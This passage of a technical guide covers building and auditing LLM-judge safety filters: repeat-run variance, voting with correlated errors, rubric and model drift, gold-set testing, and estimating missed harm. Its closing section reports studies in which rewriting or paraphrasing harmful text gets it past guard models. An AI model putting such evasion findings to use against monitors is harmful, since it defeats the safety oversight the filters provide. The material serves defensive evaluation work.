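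Fewer repeat tests cover safety labels. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that five current judges, including GPT-6 Astra, changed 4.0 to 8.6 percent of their decisions when rerun on the same safety cases. Weng and colleagues' reruns changed a similar share of verdicts on the safety of software agents, 0.7 to 6.8 percent.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, appear to have found much less variation. They ran content-moderation systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times on 1,400 requests and 1,300 responses. The standard deviation of each system's accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points, which they called negligible. But accuracy can stay almost constant while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between two of Yorke's runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49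 towards the other, but the overall score moved by only about a point.

A builder can estimate the hidden changes from the variation in the total. If each text has a fixed chance of a flag and the runs are independent, then:

expected share of verdicts that change between two runs = 2 × number of texts × (standard deviation)²

GPT-5.2's detection rate on the 1,100 harmful requests had a standard deviation of about 0.48 percentage points. The formula gives 2 × 1,100 × 0.0048², or about 5 percent of verdicts. The estimate is rough because it comes from only five runs, but it agrees with the other safety tests. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline requests, so the share could be higher on the near misses that a similarity search retrieves.

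### What voting can fix

One response is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five is right with a probability of:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Votes from one judge are far from independent, because a judge that gets a text wrong once will usually get it wrong again. Yang and colleagues measured how much this reduces the benefit of voting. They ran Qwen3 and MiniMax judges several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, the set of misleading comparisons they had used to test position bias, and on PandaLM, a broader set of 894 comparisons. They used the votes to estimate the *error correlation*, ρ, which is 0 when errors in different runs are independent and 1 when every run makes the same errors.

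Their model gives each text its own probability, q, that the judge will be right about it. The values of q follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with two parameters:

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. When ρ is close to 0, s is large and q is close to p for every text, so the votes are nearly independent. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and q is close to 0 or 1 for most texts. The judge then gets each of those texts right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so extra votes change very little.

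For a judge with 80 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.7, s is 0.43, α is 0.34 and β is 0.09. The number of correct votes out of five follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, with probabilities of 0.044, 0.068 and 0.694 for three, four and five correct votes. The majority is therefore right 80.7 percent of the time, less than one percentage point better than a single vote. The table lists results for other correlations.

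| Error correlation | Majority of five is right | All five votes agree | Wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 54% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 97% | 19% |

On LLMBar, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges and 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges. Predictions that assumed independence missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The beta-binomial model reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

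Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, was right on 46.3 percent of LLMBar comparisons with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Replacing it with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy to 61.7 percent with a single vote. A larger or newer judge isn't always better, and the MiniMax releases tested showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. Still, a builder considering five votes should first test whether one vote from a stronger judge does better.

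Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7 percent on LLMBar, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0 percent. Some of the gains during debates may also be artificial, because the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't parse a judge's first reply. It didn't count how often this happened.

A builder can estimate the error correlation for a judge with two possible verdicts from its accuracy on a gold set, p, and the share of verdicts that change between two runs, d:

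ρ = 1 − d / (2 × p × (1 − p))

If accuracy is 80 percent and 5 percent of verdicts change between runs, ρ is 1 − 0.05/0.32, or about 0.84. Five votes would then raise accuracy only to 80.2 percent. Voting can remove the random part of a judge's errors, but that part is small for a fairly stable judge.

Yagubyan found that 11 runs were needed for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95 percent of the time. This helps in deciding how many runs are needed for a stable verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

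### Panels of different models

Yang and colleagues' juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict, although mixing models seems a better way to get independent votes. Kohli (2026) studied this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs was the one that 100 people chose most often.

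The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, but it would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A builder needs labelled texts to identify the best model, but those labels may help more than eight extra judges would.

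Choosing one model from each family didn't help, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Many of the statements were ambiguous even to people, which could explain some shared errors. But on the 179 statement pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models still provided only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimated that ten people provide four to six, so a human reviewer may add more new information than another model.

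### Stable errors

The judges in Kohli's panel were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. A single judge's repeated verdicts can also agree and be wrong, because its training or rubric may lead it to the same mistake in every run.

For example, a judge using the first pesticide rubric may flag the storage guide's page of toxic doses every time, so a vote among 50 runs would return the same false positive. Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were stable but strongly position-biased, ranked 19th of 21 on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study.

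### A procedure for repeat tests

Repeated runs are more useful for finding doubtful texts than for correcting errors by majority vote. In the example with an error correlation of 0.7, five runs disagree on 20 percent of texts, and the majority is right on only 57 percent of those. If accurate reviewers decided those texts instead, overall accuracy would rise from 80.7 to 89 percent. The judge gets the remaining 11 percent wrong in all five runs, so the builder needs a gold set to find them.

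To find the unstable texts, a builder can take a few hundred candidates from the search, including plenty of near misses, and run the judge on each one five to ten times. The model, prompt and temperature should match those in the working filter. The builder should turn off caching, because stored replies would make the judge look perfectly stable, and spread the runs over several days, because server load varies. Five runs will expose about two-thirds of texts with a 20 percent flip rate, and ten runs almost 90 percent.

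A change of label matters most when it changes what the filter does. If the filter blocks both HARMFUL and UNSURE texts, a switch between those labels has no immediate effect, but a switch from HARMFUL to HARMLESS lets the text through.

People should then label the unstable texts without seeing the judge's verdicts. As Yorke points out, repeated runs can't show whether a text is ambiguous or the judge is erratic. If the reviewers readily agree, the rubric may be missing a rule or the judge may be too weak. If they disagree about what the rubric requires, the builder should clarify it. The newspaper account of a poisoning trial is a likely example, since the revised pesticide rubric supports two verdicts on it. Other texts, such as the question about how much weedkiller would kill a dog, lack the necessary information and should go to a reviewer or receive the UNSURE label.

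After each change to the rubric, the builder should rerun the same sample and check accuracy on the gold set, because a new rule can make the judge give the same wrong answer every time.

In live use, running the judge five times on every message may take too much compute. A simpler option is to run it twice in parallel and send disagreements to a reviewer, although this catches a text with a 20 percent flip rate only 32 percent of the time. If the judge returns a score, the filter can instead repeat only the verdicts near the threshold, where changes are most likely. The filter can also store each verdict and reuse it when someone resends the identical text. This stops an attacker from resending a message until it passes, but a slightly reworded copy will still get a new verdict.

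## Rubric drift and changes of model

Repeated runs measure how much a judge's verdicts vary when nothing else changes. Over months, the rubric, the model and the incoming texts can also change. *Rubric drift* is a change over time in how a judge or reviewer applies a rubric, whether or not anyone has edited its text. People use the word "drift" for four events. A builder can tell them apart with a gold set because the texts in it never change.

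| What changes | How it appears in the data |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the rubric | Verdicts on the gold set change from the date of the edit |
| The authors change what they mean by the rubric | The judge's verdicts on the gold set stay the same, but people who relabel it disagree with the old labels |
| The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Verdicts on the gold set change, although the builder changed nothing |
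| Different texts arrive | Verdicts and labels on the gold set stay the same, but the topics, similarity scores or verdicts of live texts change |

The flag rate can stay steady through all four changes. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages a week, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 200 messages, 160 of them correctly. A new model then misses 40 of those 160 and flags 40 more harmless messages instead. The filter still flags 200 messages, but its recall and precision have both fallen from 80 to 60 percent. A rubric edit can have the same effect. So can a change in content, if attackers adopt wording that the judge misses while a news story brings in more harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. When the rubric's authors change their minds, the flag rate doesn't move, because the verdicts stay the same and only their correctness changes.

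Average scores can also stay nearly the same when many individual scores change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average correctness score for chatbot answers fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models scored 30 percent of the answers differently.

### When the authors change their minds

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for changes in what people want from a rubric as they apply it. Nine software practitioners graded a language model's output while designing automatic checks for it. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require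 only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues suspect that such criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see.

Some of these changes are clear improvements. During user tests in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant added a patient's age to criteria that already covered blood loss, after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see. The looser proper-noun rule could be either. A builder can check by applying a proposed rule to texts that nobody had read when the rule was written.

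The pesticide rubric could drift in this way when a reviewer reads a request for help poisoning a neighbour's beehives. The rubric counts farm animals as victims, which arguably includes honeybees, but it also labels advice on killing insects HARMLESS. If the reviewer labels the request HARMFUL without changing the rubric, the judge may start to look less accurate although it hasn't changed. Adding bees to the definition of a victim would also require amending the exclusion for insects. *ValiAssist* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automated feedback to programming students, warns that criteria added along the way may overlap or conflict.

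People's standards can also shift while their criteria stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports two rounds of human ratings of research ideas. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the rating of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points, and the improvement disappeared after correction for that rise. Builders can detect such shifts by mixing some old gold items, with their labels removed, into each new batch that reviewers label.

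### When the provider changes the model

The best-documented case is Google's Perspective tool. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 prompts that it had first scored by 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. They also rescored the unchanged outputs of a recent method for making language models less toxic, and the method's toxicity score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent within months of publication. A researcher who compared fresh scores for a new method with older published scores could therefore mistake a change in the tool for progress.

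OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibration. Requesting a dated version, where one exists, reduces this risk, but dated versions become old. The test results in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, are from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets.

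A model may also change without a new version number. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and tested whether the average log probabilities of the possible tokens had shifted. They detected 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

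This is a cheap alarm for builders whose provider returns log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned them. The alarm also reacts to hardware or software changes that may barely affect verdicts, so it is a reason to rerun the gold set and check whether the verdicts have changed.

Li tested running gold items continuously. The judge rescored one of 200 human-labelled texts for every five live items, and a monitor tracked the gap between its scores and the human labels. A change in live content can't affect that gap, so a shift suggests that the judge has changed. The monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled texts and one rescoring per 20 live items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

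A fixed set of texts can't reveal new kinds of harm, so people also need to read fresh ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 items, weighted towards new content. During a large trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week. The reviews can still catch gaps in the rubric that the drift statistics miss.

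### Locking the rubric and requiring quotations

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system designed to stop a judge from reinterpreting its rubric for every text. A language model first converts the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of each score and rules for evidence. The system reuses this version for every text and stores it with a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The judge marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which software checks against the text where possible. A small statistical model, fitted to 200 human-scored texts, converts the marks into a final score.

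On student essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.46 for a plain scoring prompt. The measure is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Fitting the plain prompt's scores to the same 200 texts raised its agreement to 0.54, so this adjustment accounts for about a third of the difference.

The evidence for locking itself is weaker. Kappa on the essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68 without the locked version, and by about as much without the evidence requirement. Both lower figures had standard errors over 0.04, so either drop could be chance. But removing either part also lowered kappa on the three other datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07, which suggests a small benefit. None of the tasks involved safety, and all the models date from 2024.

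Matching hashes show that the rubric's text has not changed, but a new model may apply it differently. Similarly, software can check that a quotation appears in a text, but not whether it justifies the verdict.

Quotations also can't replace the text. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, collected 24,000 judgments on pairs of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows how often they agreed with human preferences.

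| What the judge did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the answers | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Listed criteria and quoted evidence, then decided in the same call | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Recorded evidence in one call, then decided from that record alone in another | 71.7% | 70.0% |

In Singh's tests, requesting evidence did no harm, but hiding the original answers from the final call lowered agreement by 4 to 6 points. It also made verdicts 8 to 10 points more likely to change when the answers swapped places. Splitting the work into separate calls may have contributed, since Singh didn't test separate calls with the answers visible. A safety filter should store the quotations for reviewers and give the judge the whole candidate. If a verdict changes, comparing the old and new quotations may help a reviewer find the words that led to the disagreement.

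### Version records and gold-set reruns

To trace a change, the builder needs to know exactly what produced each verdict.

| Store with each verdict | Problem it can help to explain |
|---|---|
| Rubric version and hash | An edit to one class changed verdicts in another |
| Full prompt, including the order of options and examples | A reordered list shifted borderline verdicts |
| Model version and settings | The provider replaced the model |
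| Parser version and its rule for unreadable replies | A new model formatted its replies differently, and the software recorded them as HARMLESS |
| Versions of the embedding model, reference set and index | A harmful text never reached the judge |

Pinterest keeps similar records for its daily measurements of harmful content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

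The builder should rerun the gold set after every change to any of these parts. Some gold items should go through the search as well as the judge, because a test of the judge alone can't detect a faulty index. If the model and rubric have to change together, the builder can test all four combinations of the old and new versions to see which change had which effect.

Nobody should use the gold set to tune the rubric. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, revised a rubric that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve classes. They diagnosed its errors on 573 development reports, where two edits raised F1 for the "other" class from 0.40 to 0.57. On 1,045 separate reports, F1 for that class rose from 0.43 to 0.54, a smaller gain that is the better guide to future performance.

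Before editing the rubric, Tai and Li read five to ten examples of each common error to find its cause. They revised it only if its wording was unclear or inconsistent. In one class, the errors came from the human labels, which differed between nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. For each edit, they recorded the old and new wording, the reason, the error it targeted and the effect they expected.

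An edit to one category can affect others, as in the hate speech filter described earlier. F1 for riots rose from 0.725 to 0.771 on the separate reports, although nobody had edited that class. With a second rubric, an edit based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 on the edited class by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Builders should therefore test each edit with the model that will run in the filter.

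### A paired test

Suppose a builder runs a new model on 500 gold items with the same rubric and prompt. The new model changes 30 of the old model's verdicts, 22 to "unsafe" and 8 to "safe". The flag rate rises by (22 − 8) / 500, or 2.8 percentage points.

Thirty changes are 6 percent of the verdicts, which is not alarming in itself. In the safety tests described earlier, current judges changed 4.0 to 8.6 percent of their decisions when researchers simply reran them. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often. The *exact McNemar test* ignores the 470 unchanged verdicts and calculates how often 30 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8:

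p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 8,656,937 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.016

C(30, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 30 changes. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1.6 percent of the time, so the new model is probably stricter. If software can't read some replies, the builder can do as Yang and colleagues did and apply this test only to items where both judges gave readable verdicts.

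A stricter model isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose the gold labels show that 12 of the 22 newly flagged texts are harmful, and that 5 of the 8 newly cleared texts are harmless. The new model has then corrected 17 errors and made 13 new ones, and the same test on those counts gives a p of about 0.58. That is no good evidence that accuracy changed, but the balance of errors has shifted, because the filter now catches nine more harmful texts and wrongly flags five more harmless ones. Some builders would welcome that change.

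A high p doesn't prove that nothing changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. With 30 changes, p falls below 0.05 only when the split reaches 21 to 9, so the test would miss most smaller shifts. The builder should read all 30 texts whatever the result.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests with a threshold of 0.05 have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Li repeated an ordinary statistical test after every new gold result, and it gave a false alarm in 75 percent of the simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. His monitor limits false alarms however often someone checks it. A simpler remedy for monthly tests is to divide the threshold by twelve, but the tests will then miss more real changes.

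### Fixed or revised rubrics

A fixed rubric keeps this year's results comparable with last year's, but it also preserves its authors' oversights and can leave new harms uncounted. A revised rubric can include those harms, but a rise in the flag rate may then come from the new definition rather than from more harm.

The best compromise is to use the two rubrics for different purposes. The live filter should follow the revised rubric, since there's little reason to keep allowing a known harm just to keep the trend data consistent. To measure trends, the builder can keep applying the old rubric to a random sample of texts. If the old rubric flags 40 of 2,000 sampled texts and the new one flags 55, the difference of 15 comes from the change of rubric, apart from ordinary variation between runs. Grouping minor revisions into a few releases a year reduces the number of these comparisons, while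 urgent revisions can go live at once.

The gold labels have to match the rubric's meaning. An edit that only clarifies that meaning doesn't change which labels are correct. If an edit makes poisoning bees count as harm when it didn't before, people must relabel the affected gold items, or the judge's correct answers under the new rule will be scored as errors. The builder should also keep the old labels for testing the old rubric.

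### When to recompute past verdicts

After the judge or rubric changes, past verdicts need recomputing before anyone compares them with new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any result they can't rescore.

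When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the builder should run the old and new models on the same texts while both are available. This comparison requires access to the texts and a working judge. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which researchers won't be able to score new texts on its scale.

Verdicts that still affect decisions also need recomputing. These include stored verdicts that the filter reuses for identical messages, labels for training a smaller classifier, and decisions about which documents to keep in a training corpus. A year-old refusal in a chat usually needs no new verdict.

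The builder can start with the borderline cases, which include texts labelled UNSURE, scores near the threshold and verdicts that changed in repeated runs. If these make up 50,000 of a million stored verdicts, the builder can re-judge all of them, plus a random 1,000 of the remaining 950,000. If none of the 1,000 changes, the rate of change among the clear cases is probably below 0.3 percent. That could still be as many as 2,850 changed verdicts, which may be too many if the harm is severe.

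Re-judging stored candidates won't find texts that the search never retrieved. After adding a new harm to the rubric, the builder should add examples of it to the reference set and search the old texts again. Changing the embedding model also requires re-embedding both the texts and the reference set and searching again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

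## Measuring the whole filter and setting its threshold

Rerunning a gold set shows whether the judge has changed, but a builder also needs to know how many harmful documents the whole filter catches and how many of its flags are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in a corpus are harmful. The search passes 20,000 candidates to the judge, including 900 of the harmful ones. The judge flags 95 percent of those 900 and 3 percent of the 19,100 harmless candidates.

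| What the judge reads | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 candidates | 3% | 855 | 573 | 60% | 85.5% |
| 20,000 candidates, more near misses | 10% | 855 | 1,910 | 31% | 85.5% |
| All 1,000,000 documents | 3% | 950 | 29,970 | 3% | 95% |

In every row, the judge catches the same share of the harmful documents it reads. The search makes the judge's flags more precise by raising the share of harmful documents from 0.1 percent in the corpus to 4.5 percent among the candidates.

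The last row may make the judge look a little worse than it would be, since it would probably make fewer mistakes on unrelated documents, such as bread recipes, than on near misses. But to reach 60 percent precision on the whole corpus, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 1,600.

### Correcting a raw count

The filter flagged 1,428 documents, but only 900 of the candidates are harmful. A builder who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true number with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. *Efficient Inference* starts from the fact that the flags are a mixture of two groups, the harmful texts that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for the number of harmful texts gives:

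harmful candidates = (flags − false positive rate × candidates) / (recall − false positive rate)

In this example, the estimate is (1,428 − 0.03 × 20,000) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 828 / 0.92 = 900 harmful candidates. The formula doesn't show which candidates are harmful, and it leaves out the 100 harmful documents that the search missed.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were really 2 percent, the same 1,428 flags would imply about 1,105 harmful candidates, and if it were 4 percent, about 690. The builder has to estimate both error rates from a *calibration set* of texts that people have labelled, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include that uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimated harmful share is:

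[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here p is the share of the n candidates that the judge flags, h is the corrected harmful share, f is the false positive rate and r is the judge's recall. The calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful texts. With 200 of each, the estimate is 900 harmful candidates, give or take about 500. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the harmless texts, because a small error in f applies to 19,100 documents. Labelling 2,000 harmless texts instead of 200 narrows the margin to about 180.

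Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to decide how many harmful and harmless texts to add. In this example, the best split is about 17 harmless texts for every harmful one.

The correction can fail badly when a builder takes the error rates from different material. Suppose the calibration set contains few near misses and gives a false positive rate of 3 percent, but the rate on real candidates is 10 percent. The judge then flags 2,765 documents, and the formula reduces this only to about 2,350, although the true number is still 900. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own judge, which decided which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a recall of 87.1 percent and a false positive rate of 3.2 percent. The paper calls it plausible but untested that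 these rates also hold for pairs of comments by two people, because the calibration set had none. The false positive rate also rests on only three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could easily be 1 percent or 9 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's error rates can vary. He summarised them with *Youden's J*, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' biology scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

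Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, is more stable when the judge is weak. It starts with the harmful share in a labelled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's flag rates on that sample and on all the texts. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the texts being measured. The Rogan-Gladen formula allows the calibration set to have a different share of harmful texts from the texts being measured, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This suits a safety filter, because a random sample of candidates would contain few harmful texts.

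### Why missed harm is hard to measure

Precision is easy to measure, because people can label a sample of the flags. Labeling 300 of the 1,428 flags would give an estimate within about five percentage points. Measuring recall requires finding the harmful documents that the filter didn't flag, of which there are 145 here. The judge rejected 45 of these, or about one in 410 of the 18,572 unflagged candidates. The other 100 are one in 9,800 of the 980,000 documents that the search never retrieved.

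A random sample of 10,000 unretrieved documents would contain about one harmful document on average, and 36 percent of such samples would contain none. If the sample contained exactly one, the builder could conclude only that the search had missed between 2 and 550 harmful documents, and that the filter's recall was between 59 and 95 percent. The builder would need to label about 150,000 documents to reduce the margin of error to half the estimate.

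Mendu and colleagues faced this problem with a corpus of the same size. Before choosing the 491 pages that their experts labelled, they used a prompt designed for high recall to reduce 1,000,000 web pages to about 50,000. In an earlier check, the prompt had caught all of about 200 relevant pages. If those pages were typical, the prompt probably missed less than 1.5 percent of the harm. But the researchers had found those pages by searching the web for the topics in their own categories, which would tend to turn up obvious examples, so the amount of harm in the other 950,000 pages is unknown.

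The judge can reduce the work of checking a random sample of unretrieved documents. At a 3 percent false positive rate, it would flag about 300 of 10,000, and people could read those instead of the whole sample. People would still need to read the 300, because almost all of them would be false flags. This method can't find harmful documents that the judge misses.

A better sample draws more heavily from places where harm is likely. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random sampling is unbiased but imprecise when errors are rare. Its method divides the items into groups and samples from every group, favouring the items most likely to be errors. Weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased.

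In a two-stage filter, the similarity scores from the search can guide which unretrieved documents to label. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful documents the search missed are among the 50,000 that came closest to being retrieved. The builder labels 5,000 documents from that band and 5,000 from the remaining 930,000. This sample should contain nine or ten harmful documents, compared with about one in a purely random sample of the same size. Each harmful document found in the band counts as 10 in the estimate, and each one found outside it counts as 186. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 99 documents to 42. A purely random sample would need about 50,000 labels to match that.

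The gain is much smaller if the score is a poor guide to which documents were missed. With 70 of the missed documents in the band and 30 outside it, the standard error is 79, because each missed document found in the sample from outside the band adds 186 to the estimate. Harmful documents that look nothing like the reference set will have low similarity scores, so a builder should also use a score that doesn't depend on the reference set, such as one from a keyword list or a small classifier.

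### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used weighted sampling with language-model labels every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues measure *prevalence*, the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a policy, so each violating image counts in proportion to its views that day.

Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models:

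weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε keeps a low risk score from excluding an item. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection. If two items have equal views but one was ten times as likely to be chosen, that item counts a tenth as much. A change in the risk model should therefore change the estimate's precision without biasing it. When Pinterest updates the risk model, it runs the old and new versions together to check that their estimates agree.

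Across three policy areas, violating items were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in samples selected by views and risk score as in samples selected by views alone. A language model that can read images labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, using about 3,000 tokens of policy text and instructions. These labels are enough to detect a change of 5.0 to 6.5 percent in the weekly average, assuming that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues report that the system labels items about 15 times faster than human review, at less than a tenth of the cost.

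Policy specialists label a gold set, and a new measurement can't start until the model and prompt reach a minimum standard on it. After that, reviewers check the labels on a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically tests the model on a refreshed gold set. In these tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2 percent of Pinterest's human moderators' accuracy, and its F1 was within about 0.5 percent of theirs. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses specialists' labels to grade its human moderators as well as its models.

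Pinterest could correct its daily figures with the Rogan-Gladen formula, but it prefers to keep the main figure simple and monitor the error rates separately. When violations are rare, the uncorrected figure can be much too high and can understate changes in true prevalence. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1 percent, and the model has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The measured prevalence is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true figure. If true prevalence then falls by half, the measured figure falls by only 24 percent. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, the model's interpretation of the policy and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, so a better prompt might help in those areas where more labels wouldn't.

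### How judges do on safety labels

The 95 percent recall in the million-document example is optimistic for many judges, particularly on texts that differ from their usual test material. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote 100 chatbot responses in different styles, and people labelled the new versions almost exactly as they had labelled the originals. The table shows the results for responses rewritten as stories.

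| Judge | Harmful texts missed, original | Harmful texts missed, story | Harmless texts flagged, original | Harmless texts flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges became more lenient and one slightly stricter. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so each one accounts for two percentage points, and the judges date from 2024 or earlier. But if the judge in the million-document example had a similar loss and missed 24 percentage points more of the harm, the filter's recall would fall from 85.5 to 64 percent. A text may also contain wording meant to influence the judge.

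Simple rewording can have a similar effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text. Paraphrasing reversed 36 to 75 percent of their confident "unsafe" verdicts but under 1 percent of their confident "safe" verdicts. These figures don't show which verdicts were right, so some of the changes may have corrected false positives.

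More recent guard models still miss a lot of difficult material. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on about 35,000 chatbot responses to disguised Chinese requests. The guards missed between 36 and 77 percent of the unsafe responses. Six wrongly flagged 3 to 15 percent of the safe ones, and the seventh, PolyGuard, flagged 69 percent. Stronger language models supplied most of the reference labels, with experts checking samples, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The disguises also make these results worse than a builder should expect on ordinary text.

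*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four older judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks. On a balanced set, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The labels cover only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the study can't measure the harm that judge missed. This selection makes the task harder than usual, but a safety filter's judge also receives only texts that an earlier stage found suspicious.

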